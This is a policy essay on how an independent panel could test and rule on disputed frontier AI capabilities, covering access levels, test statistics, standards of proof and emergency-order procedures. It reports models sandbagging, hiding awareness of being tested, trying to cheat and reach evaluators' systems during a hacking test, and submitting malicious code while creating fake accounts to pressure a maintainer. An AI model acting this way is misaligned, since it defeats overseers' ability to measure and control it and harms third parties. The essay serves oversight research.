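None of the five defences would stop informal pressure. American law already bars people with an interest in a formal agency hearing from discussing the merits privately with the officials deciding it, and requires those officials to put any such conversation on the public record. An AI body could apply the same rule to its technical staff, who choose the tests. The rule could cover calls from the White House as well as from developers. A member who resigned would also have to publish their reasons, which would have made Fall's departure easier to interpret.

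## Getting the evidence

Even a well-protected panel can rule only on what it can examine. To judge the Fable 5 dispute, a panel would have needed Amazon's report, versions of the model with and without safeguards, and whatever officials knew about the "national security threat". Amazon, Anthropic and the government each held part of this evidence, and each had reasons not to share it.

### What each kind of access can settle

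Testers can answer more questions when they can see more of a model, but a leak would then do the developer more harm. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels. Black-box access lets testers send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and some ability to retrain it, and white-box access removes the remaining restrictions. A panel should ask for the lowest level that can answer its question.

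When the question is what ordinary users can get a model to do, the panel can test the public product with its safeguards on. The developer would only need to raise the limit on requests per account, since a low limit can leave testers with too few results.

Testers need a version without safeguards to find out what the model itself can do. The developer switches off the classifiers and supplies a "helpful-only" model, which it hasn't trained to refuse. In the Fable 5 dispute, a panel could have compared this version's success rate on hard hacking tasks with that of the public model given the "fix this code" request. Similar rates would have counted against Anthropic's position, and a much lower rate for the public model would have supported it.

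Reasoning records are the notes a model writes to itself before it answers, and logs list every action it took. Together they help testers work out whether a model failed a task because it couldn't do it, because it declined to, or because the test was faulty. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that in one of its hacking evaluations, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and even ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. A panel that saw only the score wouldn't have known that the failure was no evidence about the model's ability.

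Fine-tuning, or further training on examples that the testers choose, can bring out an ability that a model doesn't show in response to ordinary requests. It matters most for models that users can retrain themselves, because a criminal could do the same. But the training may teach the model a new skill instead of revealing an old one. A panel could check by giving a weaker model the same training. If the weaker model improved just as much, the examples probably taught the skill.

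A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its owner's involvement. Testers who can observe the model's internal activity may find signs that it recognises a test or is holding back. They can do much of this through an interface that leaves the weights on the developer's servers, so few disputes should require a copy of the weights.

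Internal test results and staff interviews help with questions about the company, such as whether it left out unfavourable tests or knew of a better set-up than the one it gave outsiders. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. A panel should read the internal results itself, because such an assurance would come from a party to the dispute. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI relied partly on its own experts' judgement that the model lacked long-range autonomy. A panel could have interviewed those experts separately and asked what they had seen.

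### Assurance levels and minimum conditions

The more of the evidence a developer selected, the less a panel can trust it. Brundage and colleagues describe four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of whole companies, with auditors taking less on trust at each higher level.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Requests to several versions of the model, with safeguards on or off; reasoning records; some company documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
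| 2 (moderate) | Months | A partial view of the model's internals; safety documents; staff interviews; samples of logs and training data | Problems in whatever they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | Several years | A full view of all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
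| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice; checks on the hardware | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only level 1 was achievable. They expected level 2 to become achievable by the middle of the year, and the other two levels in 2027 at the earliest.

Level 1 isn't rigorous enough for a dispute, because its auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking, and the company has something to gain from the answer. Level 2 is much better but takes months. A panel could save time by examining only one ability to the depth of level 2. For example, it can find out whether one request unlocks a model's hacking ability without knowing how Anthropic allocates its computers.

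AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for a single outside evaluation. According to the summary by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), testers must at least be able to send the model any request, and ideally see its internals. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must also control what they test, how they test it and how they present the results. Brundage and colleagues add that the standard requires testers to disclose conflicts of interest and bans pay that depends on the findings.

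A law could adopt these conditions for a panel but would have to make them more specific. AEF-1 requires "sufficient" technical access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify which kind of access is necessary when. A developer and a regulator could both claim to be following it while disagreeing about whether testers may fine-tune the model. The law could settle this by listing the access testers need for each type of question.

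Evaluators often have little time to test a model. The EU's code for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A panel with a two-week deadline would have only ten business days. It could still do useful work if its staff already had access to every frontier model and kept tests ready, but it should call its ruling provisional.

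The body also needs its own computing. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that people who designed a test without controlling the computing, data and model access it required were at most partly independent. A panel that ran its tests on free computing credits from a developer would also be at most partly independent.

### Why a failed test is weak evidence

Suppose testers give a model 100 independent attempts at a task and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 3%. So the testers can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 3%. (As a rule of thumb, the limit is three divided by the number of attempts.) An attacker who made 50 attempts with a 3% chance each time would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the limit to 0.3% would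 take about 1,000 attempts, which could cost $500,000 at $500 an attempt.

Attempts are often less independent than they look. The 100 attempts might be ten on each of ten company networks. If all ten attempts on each network always end the same way, the testers effectively have only ten results, and the model might still be able to break into up to 26% of similar networks. Grey-box access can help with questions that have short answers, because testers can read the probability the model assigns to the right answer instead of waiting for it to appear. It helps much less with an attack that takes hundreds of steps.

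The limit also applies only to the set-up that the testers tried. If they use a poor harness or too little computing, more attempts will make them more confident in the wrong answer. A panel should therefore let either side propose a stronger set-up, and should also require the developer to hand over the best one its own staff have used. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) similarly proposes that outside testers get the same kind of access as the company's own testers, unless the company can show that the outside testers don't need it. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), the European Commission's draft rules for its own evaluations, published by April, included every level of access that a developer's employees have.

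A model might also fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. They have studied this with "password-locked" models, which they train to hide an ability unless the request contains a password. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of papers from December 2025, reports that training these models not to refuse failed to bring out the hidden ability, as did training them on tasks where they weren't holding back. Sandbagging that researchers didn't train into a model could be harder to detect, or easier if the model reasoned about it openly. Either way, a panel allowed to fine-tune a model could still miss a hidden ability.

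### Models that suspect a test

A model has more opportunity to hold back if it can tell a test from real use. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time when UK AISI tested it, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The 80% and 96% figures measure different things, so they don't establish a trend. A model that considers that it might be in a test may also still behave normally.

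There is less evidence on how much these suspicions matter. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. The company gave little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Apollo Research and OpenAI measured an effect in an older model, o3, by editing its reasoning. Removing passages about a possible test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

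These experiments show that a model's behaviour in a test can be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, which matters for a panel that relies on the model performing as well as it can. They concern how models tend to behave, so they don't show that any model has hidden a hacking ability.

A model's reasoning won't always show that it suspects a test. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic found signs of test awareness in the internal activity of Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, 6.5% of the time, but the model mentioned it only 0.8% of the time. Anthropic can suppress some of those internal signals, and Apollo Research wants outside testers to have the same tool. Testers can also build more convincing tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up that models couldn't reliably distinguish from real deployment. A panel could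 use both methods and see whether the model's score changes.

### Keeping the evidence intact

Developers update models often, so two laboratories might test different versions without realising it. When a case begins, the developer should freeze the disputed version, along with its standing instructions, classifiers and harness. A neutral custodian could record a digital fingerprint of the files, since altered files would produce a different one.

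The fingerprint wouldn't prove that the public uses the frozen version. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* notes that checking this is a difficult problem in itself. Brundage and colleagues suggest developing statistical signatures, so that testers could compare patterns in the two versions' answers.

The custodian should also keep a log of every test. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government testing institutes, published guidance for outside testers. It covers how to record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*. The log should also include failed and abandoned runs, or either side could present only the runs that supported its case.

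Sport has a useful method for checking a contested result. Officials divide an athlete's urine between two sealed bottles. If the laboratory finds a banned substance in the first, the athlete can ask for the second to be tested and be present when it is opened. Officials normally drop the case if the second test doesn't confirm the first. However, the same laboratory usually tests both bottles, so it may repeat a mistake.

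The method's reliability also depends on who controls the laboratory. An investigation for the World Anti-Doping Agency found that Russian officials at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi passed samples through a hole in the laboratory wall, opened the supposedly tamper-proof bottles and replaced the urine.

An AI panel should reserve a second copy of the frozen version and have it tested by a different laboratory that neither party runs. Copies of a model are identical and don't deteriorate, but their answers vary by chance, so the two scores will rarely match exactly. If each laboratory made 200 independent attempts, chance could easily explain success rates of 25% and 20%. A gap as large as the one between 25% and 15% would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, and the panel should then look for a difference in how the laboratories ran the test.

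Both laboratories would need secure test systems. During a UK AISI hacking evaluation in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm and that the institute has since strengthened its containment and monitoring.

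### Trade secrets and classified findings

Developers have good reasons to worry about outside access. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts in a project that Google supported. They list seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model, stolen log-in details and access that continues after the work ends. Charnock and colleagues add that testers who work with several developers may carry knowledge from one to another, and that supervising outsiders takes staff time and can interfere with a release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves developers a lot of discretion.

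Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks. A developer can give testers accounts that expire automatically, record what the testers open and let them read the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room. It can also appoint one person to handle their requests. Brundage and colleagues explain that companies negotiating a merger use "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict. A panel could give such a team the developer's secrets and have it report only what is relevant to the question.

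These precautions should be enough for a narrow dispute. A permanent body with access to every leading developer's unreleased models is a bigger risk because, Nguyen and colleagues warn, it would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. Such a body should leave the weights with the developers wherever possible and keep no more confidential material than its cases require.

The panel also has to keep its test tasks secret. If it sends them to a developer's servers, the developer can read them and could train its next model on them. Handing the model's weights to the testers would avoid this. But according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a team led by Andrew Trask of OpenMined has reported that it knows of no outside evaluator who has ever received frontier weights for that purpose.

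Trask's team instead puts the model and the tasks into a secure enclave, computing hardware that uses cryptography to protect its contents from both sides. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports that in the method's first live use, the team ran private tests from MLCommons on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the fastest and cheapest model in its family, in an enclave on Google's own cloud. A suspicious opponent would want to see the method work with a larger model on somebody else's machines. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a related design that would let testers study a model's internal activity without seeing its weights.

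Relying on classified evidence can be unfair, because a developer can't answer evidence it isn't allowed to see. Panel members with security clearance could examine the evidence, and a cleared lawyer could challenge it for the developer, as special advocates do in some British national security cases.

Nguyen and colleagues propose reporting results in three tiers: unclassified ratings for the public, confidential findings for the developer and classified details of the ability. They want these tiers in place before the first classified finding, since officials tend to classify more when nobody has set a limit. A small group of cleared intelligence staff could use their knowledge of real threats to improve the tests but wouldn't write them. The public tier should contain more than a rating. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canadian government guidance from ISED, asks evaluators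 to explain why they developed a test and which contexts its results apply to. A panel could usually do that without revealing the tasks.

### When a party withholds evidence

Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification. In a court, this means assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it. But under the two financial auditing standards they cite, ISA 705 and AS 3105, an auditor who can't get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, and doesn't assume that the accounts are false. A panel's equivalent would be to answer "not determined". If a developer may keep selling the model after that answer, it could benefit from hiding evidence.

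Anti-doping rules are much harsher. An athlete who refuses to give a sample commits an offence and normally faces a four-year ban, the same as for deliberate doping. This makes sense because an honest athlete has little to lose by giving a sample. An honest developer, however, might refuse to hand over its model's weights for fear of theft.

If a party refuses to provide evidence, the panel should first ask it to explain why, and then offer a safer way to provide the same information, such as a supervised room or an enclave. If the party still refuses, the panel could draw an inference only about the point that the missing evidence would have settled. For example, if a developer wouldn't supply a version without safeguards, the panel could count each task the public model refuses as a success, as OpenAI already does in its own threshold tests. But a refusal to hand over the weights shouldn't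 count as proof that a model can hack, especially if the panel could have found out in another way.

The government should face the same rule. If the Commerce Department had refused to show its evidence about Fable 5 even to cleared members, the panel should have ruled as though that evidence didn't exist. Amazon's report is a harder case, because Amazon wasn't a party, and its silence shouldn't count against Anthropic or the government. The panel would need legal power to order outsiders to hand over documents, and to fine those that refuse enough to matter to a company of Amazon's size.

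## Hearing the case and issuing the ruling

The panel hears only cases that someone files, so the filing rules determine which disputes reach it. A developer needs the right to challenge a restriction on its model, and a government agency needs the right to ask about a model that worries it. The public advocate could file cases about models that the agency has allowed, including cases prompted by a tip from a company such as Amazon.

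Employees need the same route, because an engineer who knows that a company left an unfavourable test out of its report may be the only person able to start a case about it. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

Rival companies might file cases just to delay a competitor's release. A filing should therefore include the exact inputs, settings and outputs, and the official who sorts the questions should reject it within two days if testers can't reproduce the result. Filing a case shouldn't by itself restrict the model.

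### How sure the panel has to be

A ruling can be wrong in two ways. It can lead officials to restrict a model that lacks the dangerous ability, causing a loss *C* in sales and in work that users couldn't do. Or it can lead them to clear a model that has the ability, causing harm *M* to the public. The standard of proof, which is how probable a claim must be before the body accepts it, should depend on how *C* compares with *M*.

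Let *p* be the probability that the model has the ability, *C* the loss from restricting a model that lacks it, and *M* the loss from clearing a model that has it. The expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C* if officials restrict the model and *pM* if they clear it. Officials should restrict it when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which simplifies to *p* > *C*/(*C* + *M*).

| Cost of a wrongful clearance (*M*) | Restrict when the probability exceeds |
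|---|---|
| One-nineteenth of *C* | 95% |
| Equal to *C* | 50% |
| 3 times *C* | 25% |
| 9 times *C* | 10% |
| 19 times *C* | 5% |
| 99 times *C* | 1% |

The 50% line is the "more likely than not" standard that the C8 Science Panel used. The sample question about hacking company networks required 95% confidence for a yes. That threshold is sensible for reporting a test. But if officials restricted models only after such a yes, they would in effect be treating a wrongful restriction as about 19 times as bad as a wrongful clearance. Few regulators would accept that ratio for a model that might help criminals hack hospitals. The panel should therefore publish a probability alongside its ruling of yes, no or "not determined".

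The probability must reflect both the members' estimate before the test and the test's accuracy. Suppose they start with a 20% chance that the model has the ability. The test detects the ability 90% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it isn't. If the model fails, the probability drops to (0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9), or 2.7%. If it passes, the probability rises to 69%. With a 10% threshold, officials would clear the model if it failed the test and restrict it if it passed.

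Now suppose the testers use a poor harness, which detects the ability only half the time. If the model fails the test, the probability falls to 12%, and the model stays restricted. A developer that wants its model cleared would have good reason to help the testers find a strong harness.

The line can also move with the kind of release. Suppose a wrongful permanent restriction does 100 units of harm and a wrongful clearance does 900, which puts the line at 10%. If the developer is about to publish the model's weights, nobody can undo the release, but delaying it for two weeks of testing might do only 4 units of harm. Assuming the tests will give the right answer, officials should then wait if the probability is above 4/904, or about 0.4%. If the model instead runs on the developer's own servers, officials can still withdraw it later. A wrongful clearance would then last only the two weeks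 of testing, so both harms shrink together and the line may stay near 10%.

### Who should set the costs

Setting these costs, like setting the thresholds in the panel's question, is a value judgement that the panel shouldn't make. The official who restricted the model shouldn't make it either, because they could easily pick numbers that justified the order. A legislature could choose a line for each kind of ability before any case arises, or have a regulator do it after public consultation. The line might be 10% for hacking ability and 2% for help with biological weapons.

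*M* should include only the harm that a restriction would prevent. If criminals can download another model that does the same thing, restricting this one prevents very little harm, and the line rises towards 100%. *C* should include the harm to people who use the model for defence.

There is no agreed estimate of the damage that a model with a given hacking ability would do, and the value of a model to its users is also hard to measure. But any standard of proof implies a judgment about how bad one kind of wrong ruling is compared with the other. Officials who insist on a 50% standard because they can't estimate the harm are treating the two mistakes as equally bad.

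The ratio often doesn't need to be precise. If reasonable people put *M* anywhere between 4 and 19 times *C*, the line lies between 5% and 20%. A panel that thinks the probability is 60%, or 2%, gets the same result whichever ratio is right. The disagreement matters only when the panel's estimate falls between 5% and 20%, and more testing may move some of those estimates out of that range.

This reply doesn't work for the most extreme harms. If *M* is 10,000 times *C*, the line is about 0.01%, and no affordable test could clear any model, so the rule would ban them all. For such harms, a legislature would do better to require specific safeguards on every advanced model than to ask a panel to certify that a particular model lacks an ability.

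### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines acceptable risk using a similar comparison but gives no numbers. Its emergency procedure is much more specific, and a designer could borrow much of it.

| Step | Time allowed in the July text |
|---|---|
| A private verifier refers an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary | 72 hours after reaching that conclusion |
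| The developer asks for a hearing on a provisional order | 10 days after receiving the order |
| The Secretary holds the hearing and decides | 30 days after the request |
| A provisional order ends | After 45 days, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that is sooner |
| A final order ends | After 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it |
| The Secretary answers a request to lift an order | 14 days |

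These periods may have changed in Lori Trahan's revised bill. She published a summary on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Anyone copying the procedure should check the new version.

The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, but must normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem. The order must describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. The Secretary can limit it to certain users or uses, or to the time when a particular safeguard is missing. Narrower orders do less damage if they turn out to be wrong, so weaker evidence can justify them.

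At the hearing, the Secretary has to show the developer all the information behind the order and has the burden of proof, so the developer wins if the evidence isn't good enough. The July text requires "adequate evidence" without defining it. A 10% threshold would give the phrase a clear meaning. The government would still have the burden of proof, but it would have to show that the probability that the model is dangerous is above 10%, not that the model is definitely dangerous.

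The main weakness is that the Secretary decides whether the Secretary's own order was justified. But the bill lets the Secretary appoint a hearing officer, who could come from an independent panel. Congress could require this with a small change to the text.

A developer can't challenge a provisional order in court, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary has issued a final one. A judge can then overturn it only if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Under this bill, the 18-day restrictions on Fable 5 could have been imposed and lifted as a provisional order without any court examining the facts. Congress must receive a copy of a provisional order within three days, but the Secretary doesn't have to publish it. The public would not have seen official reasons until the fourteenth day, when the Secretary began to lift the restrictions.

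Another gap is that the Secretary must apply relevant testing methods before making the finding that a final order needs, but only if the Secretary has published any. The Secretary could realistically publish none, given that the administration's own testing framework was still secret when Conner wrote about it in October.

The July bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as Howard Lutnick did in June. They might still argue that they were acting for another reason, such as diversion to a foreign military.

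Other bills would also create emergency powers. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary order a halt almost as soon as the law passed. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm". A panel could rule on capability more easily than on whether a catastrophe is imminent, because imminence also depends on who has the model and what they intend to do with it. But a power triggered by capability alone could apply to models that nobody is about to misuse.

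### The draft that Anthropic circulated

Under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, the government would need a federal court order to restrict a model. The Commerce Department would have to petition the court and make a detailed case, separate from anything an outside evaluator had said. According to Hashim, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would cause the developer, its users and the public.

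Nathan Calvin of Encode noticed that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model unrestricted. In terms of the error-cost rule, the judge would have to count *C* but not *M*. If *M* is zero, *C*/(*C* + *M*) is 100%, so no evidence could justify a restriction. A real judge would probably consider the danger anyway, since the department's petition would focus on it. But the omission makes it easier for the developer's lawyers to argue that the judge should consider the danger only in the first part of the case and not weigh it against their client's losses.

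The evaluators would be a weak source of evidence. They could certify their own competence, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the draft's limits on state law and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints.

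The June order gave Anthropic good reason to want a judge involved. Anthropic's draft would prevent a repeat, but by making the government wait even when the danger was real. A judge who owed no deference to anyone would also have to decide alone whether a test had used a fair harness. It would be better to let the government act at once under a short-term order, and then have a court review that order, deferring to the independent panel on technical points but to neither party.

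### The cryptographers' two-week review

In November 2026, people online speculated that AI had broken widely used encryption. On 29 November, Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that researchers had set up the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to assess such advances. CIRG lists 21 members, most of them university professors, who serve in a personal capacity. On 30 November, it published a verdict on results that Anthropic had given to several of its members on 16 November, so the assessment took two weeks.

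The results concerned lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in problems about grids of points in many dimensions and is meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic had found a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice used in two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack doesn't break either standard at present. The attack needs far more computation than older ones, which are already impractical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of either standard.

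The discovery still matters because the computation needed for the new attack can grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. These systems are built from *k* components, each of size *n*, and if *k* stays fixed, the computation grows roughly as *n* to the power of log *n*. But the two standards keep *n* at 256 and become more secure by adding components, which greatly increases the computation the attack needs.

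CIRG expected others to improve the attack soon, but said it didn't know whether the improvements would make the standards easier to break, which it called the key question. In the meantime, it advised people to keep moving to the new standards and to choose the highest security level they could support. A day later, the security company Trail of Bits reached the same verdict on the standards in Ryan (2026), *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

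This is encouraging evidence that experts can assess a difficult claim in two weeks, though the conditions were unusually good. Anthropic volunteered its results, nobody was fighting over a restriction, and the members could check the mathematics without access to an unreleased model. (They used AI models to improve the attack and estimate its cost.)

An adjudicator would also need stricter rules. One member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research, helped design both of the standards under review. His knowledge was useful, but he should be a witness before an adjudicating panel, not a judge on it. The statement gives no votes, separate opinions, or estimate of the probability that a better attack will threaten the standards. A company deciding whether to install ML-KEM can't tell whether the members would put that risk at 1% or 30%.

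CIRG also relied partly on a search it hadn't seen. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, a different kind, and CIRG counted this, along with new theoretical results, as meaningful evidence that systems based on them are secure. How much Anthropic's result adds depends on how hard the company looked. CIRG asked AI companies to disclose what they try, which systems resist attack and how much effort they spend on each. A capability panel should ask developers for the same details about their failed attempts to bring out an ability.

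### The hearing and the ruling

The panel should hold its main hearing after the tests, when the two sides have results to argue about. In some Australian courts, opposing experts give evidence together. They first list what they agree on, then question each other in front of the judge. This format would suit disputes about AI models, where the disagreement may be caused by a single setting. Two engineers in the same room might have quickly worked out why GPT-5.6 Sol scored so badly on ARC-AGI-3. One day should be enough for most cases if the experts have already exchanged written reports.

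Each member should estimate the probability that the model has the disputed capability, once before seeing the test results and again after the hearing. The panel also needs to decide in advance how it will combine the final estimates. Suppose five members end up with 4%, 6%, 8%, 15% and 30%, and the threshold for restricting the model is 10%. A majority vote would clear the model, because three of the five estimates are below the threshold, but using the average of 12.6% would restrict it. Voting is probably safer, because one extreme estimate can shift an average a long way. If the panel published all five estimates, officials could see that the case was close.

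The ruling should identify the model version and the set-up, and describe what the testers didn't try. Dissenting members should also say what result would change their minds. The FRONTIER Act requires something similar of the Secretary, who must state in each order what would end it and, where possible, how the developer could correct the problem.

An advisory ruling may be enough when the official who makes the final decision has no stake in the dispute. If the government has already restricted the model, the ruling should take effect at once. A reviewing official could then have five days to overturn it with written reasons; otherwise the ruling would stand.

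### Expiry, reopening and appeal

Final orders under the July bill end after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding based on the facts at that time. Findings that a model is safe enough should expire too. Suppose a panel clears a model with a 3% chance that it already has the ability, and each month there is a 2% chance that somebody discovers a technique that gives it the ability. After *m* months, the chance that users can get the ability from the model is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98^*m*. That is 8.7% after three months and 10.5% after four, so if the limit is 10%, the clearance should last about three months. Renewal could take fairly little work, since the testers could rerun the same tasks with the best tools then available.

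Some changes should end a model's clearance immediately. The July bill counts a new fine-tuning option, the release of a model's weights or an added feature as a substantial modification if it requires a new risk assessment. A panel could use the same list and add any new harness that clearly improves the model's scores.

Restrictions need the opposite rule, or a developer could escape a restriction by retraining the model slightly. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an emergency order under the bill also covers modified versions and any later model trained largely on the restricted model's outputs. This might cover a small model that learned nothing dangerous, so its developer should be able to get a quick test of that model alone.

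A party that loses should be able to ask for a technical review by different members, who would see the original evidence and could order one more test. Complaints about the law or an unfair procedure would go to a court. To limit repeat challenges, the panel could borrow the bill's rule on repeated requests to lift an order. The Secretary can reject a second request without a full review unless it relies largely on facts that are new or weren't reasonably available the first time.

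### A hypothetical timetable for Fable 5

The hypothetical timetable below shows how a panel might have handled the June 2026 dispute if Congress had already created the panel, given it access to models and documents, and set a 10% threshold for hacking ability.

| Day | Date | Hypothetical step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Friday 12 June | The Commerce Secretary restricts security work on code with Fable 5, and files the case with his evidence |
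| 1 | 13 June | Anthropic freezes the models and classifiers, Amazon hands over its report, and the panel draws its specialists by lot |
| 3 | 15 June | After comments from both sides and the public advocate, the panel fixes the question, and members record their starting probabilities |
| 4–10 | 16–22 June | The first laboratory runs the tests |
| 12 | 24 June | The panel holds a one-day hearing |
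| 14 | 26 June | The panel announces a provisional answer and probability, and the order ends unless the probability is above 10% |
| 15–23 | 27 June–5 July | A second laboratory repeats the tests and tries any stronger set-up that either side has proposed |
| 24 | 6 July | The panel hears arguments about the new results |
| 25 | 7 July | The panel gives its final ruling and any dissents to the parties, who have five days to mark secrets |
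| 30 | 12 July | The panel publishes its reasons, and the time for a reviewing official to overturn the ruling runs out |

The question could be whether the request "fix this code" lets Fable 5's users find and exploit flaws at least 15 percentage points more often than they could with the best rival model. The laboratory would choose ten programs with flaws that are hard to find. It would make 20 attempts on each program with each of three models, using Fable 5 with the request, the rival for comparison, and Mythos 5 to measure the full ability. At up to $500 an attempt, the 600 attempts would cost at most $300,000, and repeating them at the second laboratory would double that.

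Suppose Mythos 5 succeeds 40% of the time and the rival 10%. If Fable 5 succeeds 12% of the time, its lead over the rival is 2 points, give or take about 6 (treating the attempts as independent). The panel would answer no, and the order would end on 26 June. If Fable 5 succeeds 35% of the time, its lead is 25 points, give or take 8, and the panel would answer yes. Anthropic could then train a better classifier and ask for a new test. If Fable 5 succeeds 23% of the time, its lead is 13 points, give or take 7. The panel would have to answer "not determined", but the probability that the true lead is at least 15 points might be around 30%, so the restriction would stay in place while the second laboratory worked.

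The panel wouldn't have investigated the reported suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. That is a question for intelligence officers, and the government would have had to separately justify any order based on that suspicion.

This procedure wouldn't have been much faster than what happened. Lutnick lifted the last controls on 30 June, four days after the provisional answer in the timetable and a week before the final ruling. The larger gain would have come on the first day, because an order limited to security work on code wouldn't have affected most users. The public would also have had a tested answer about Fable 5 by the end of June.

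The order should end on day 14 even if the government hands over its evidence late. If Anthropic is late in handing over the models, the order should last one extra day for each day of delay.
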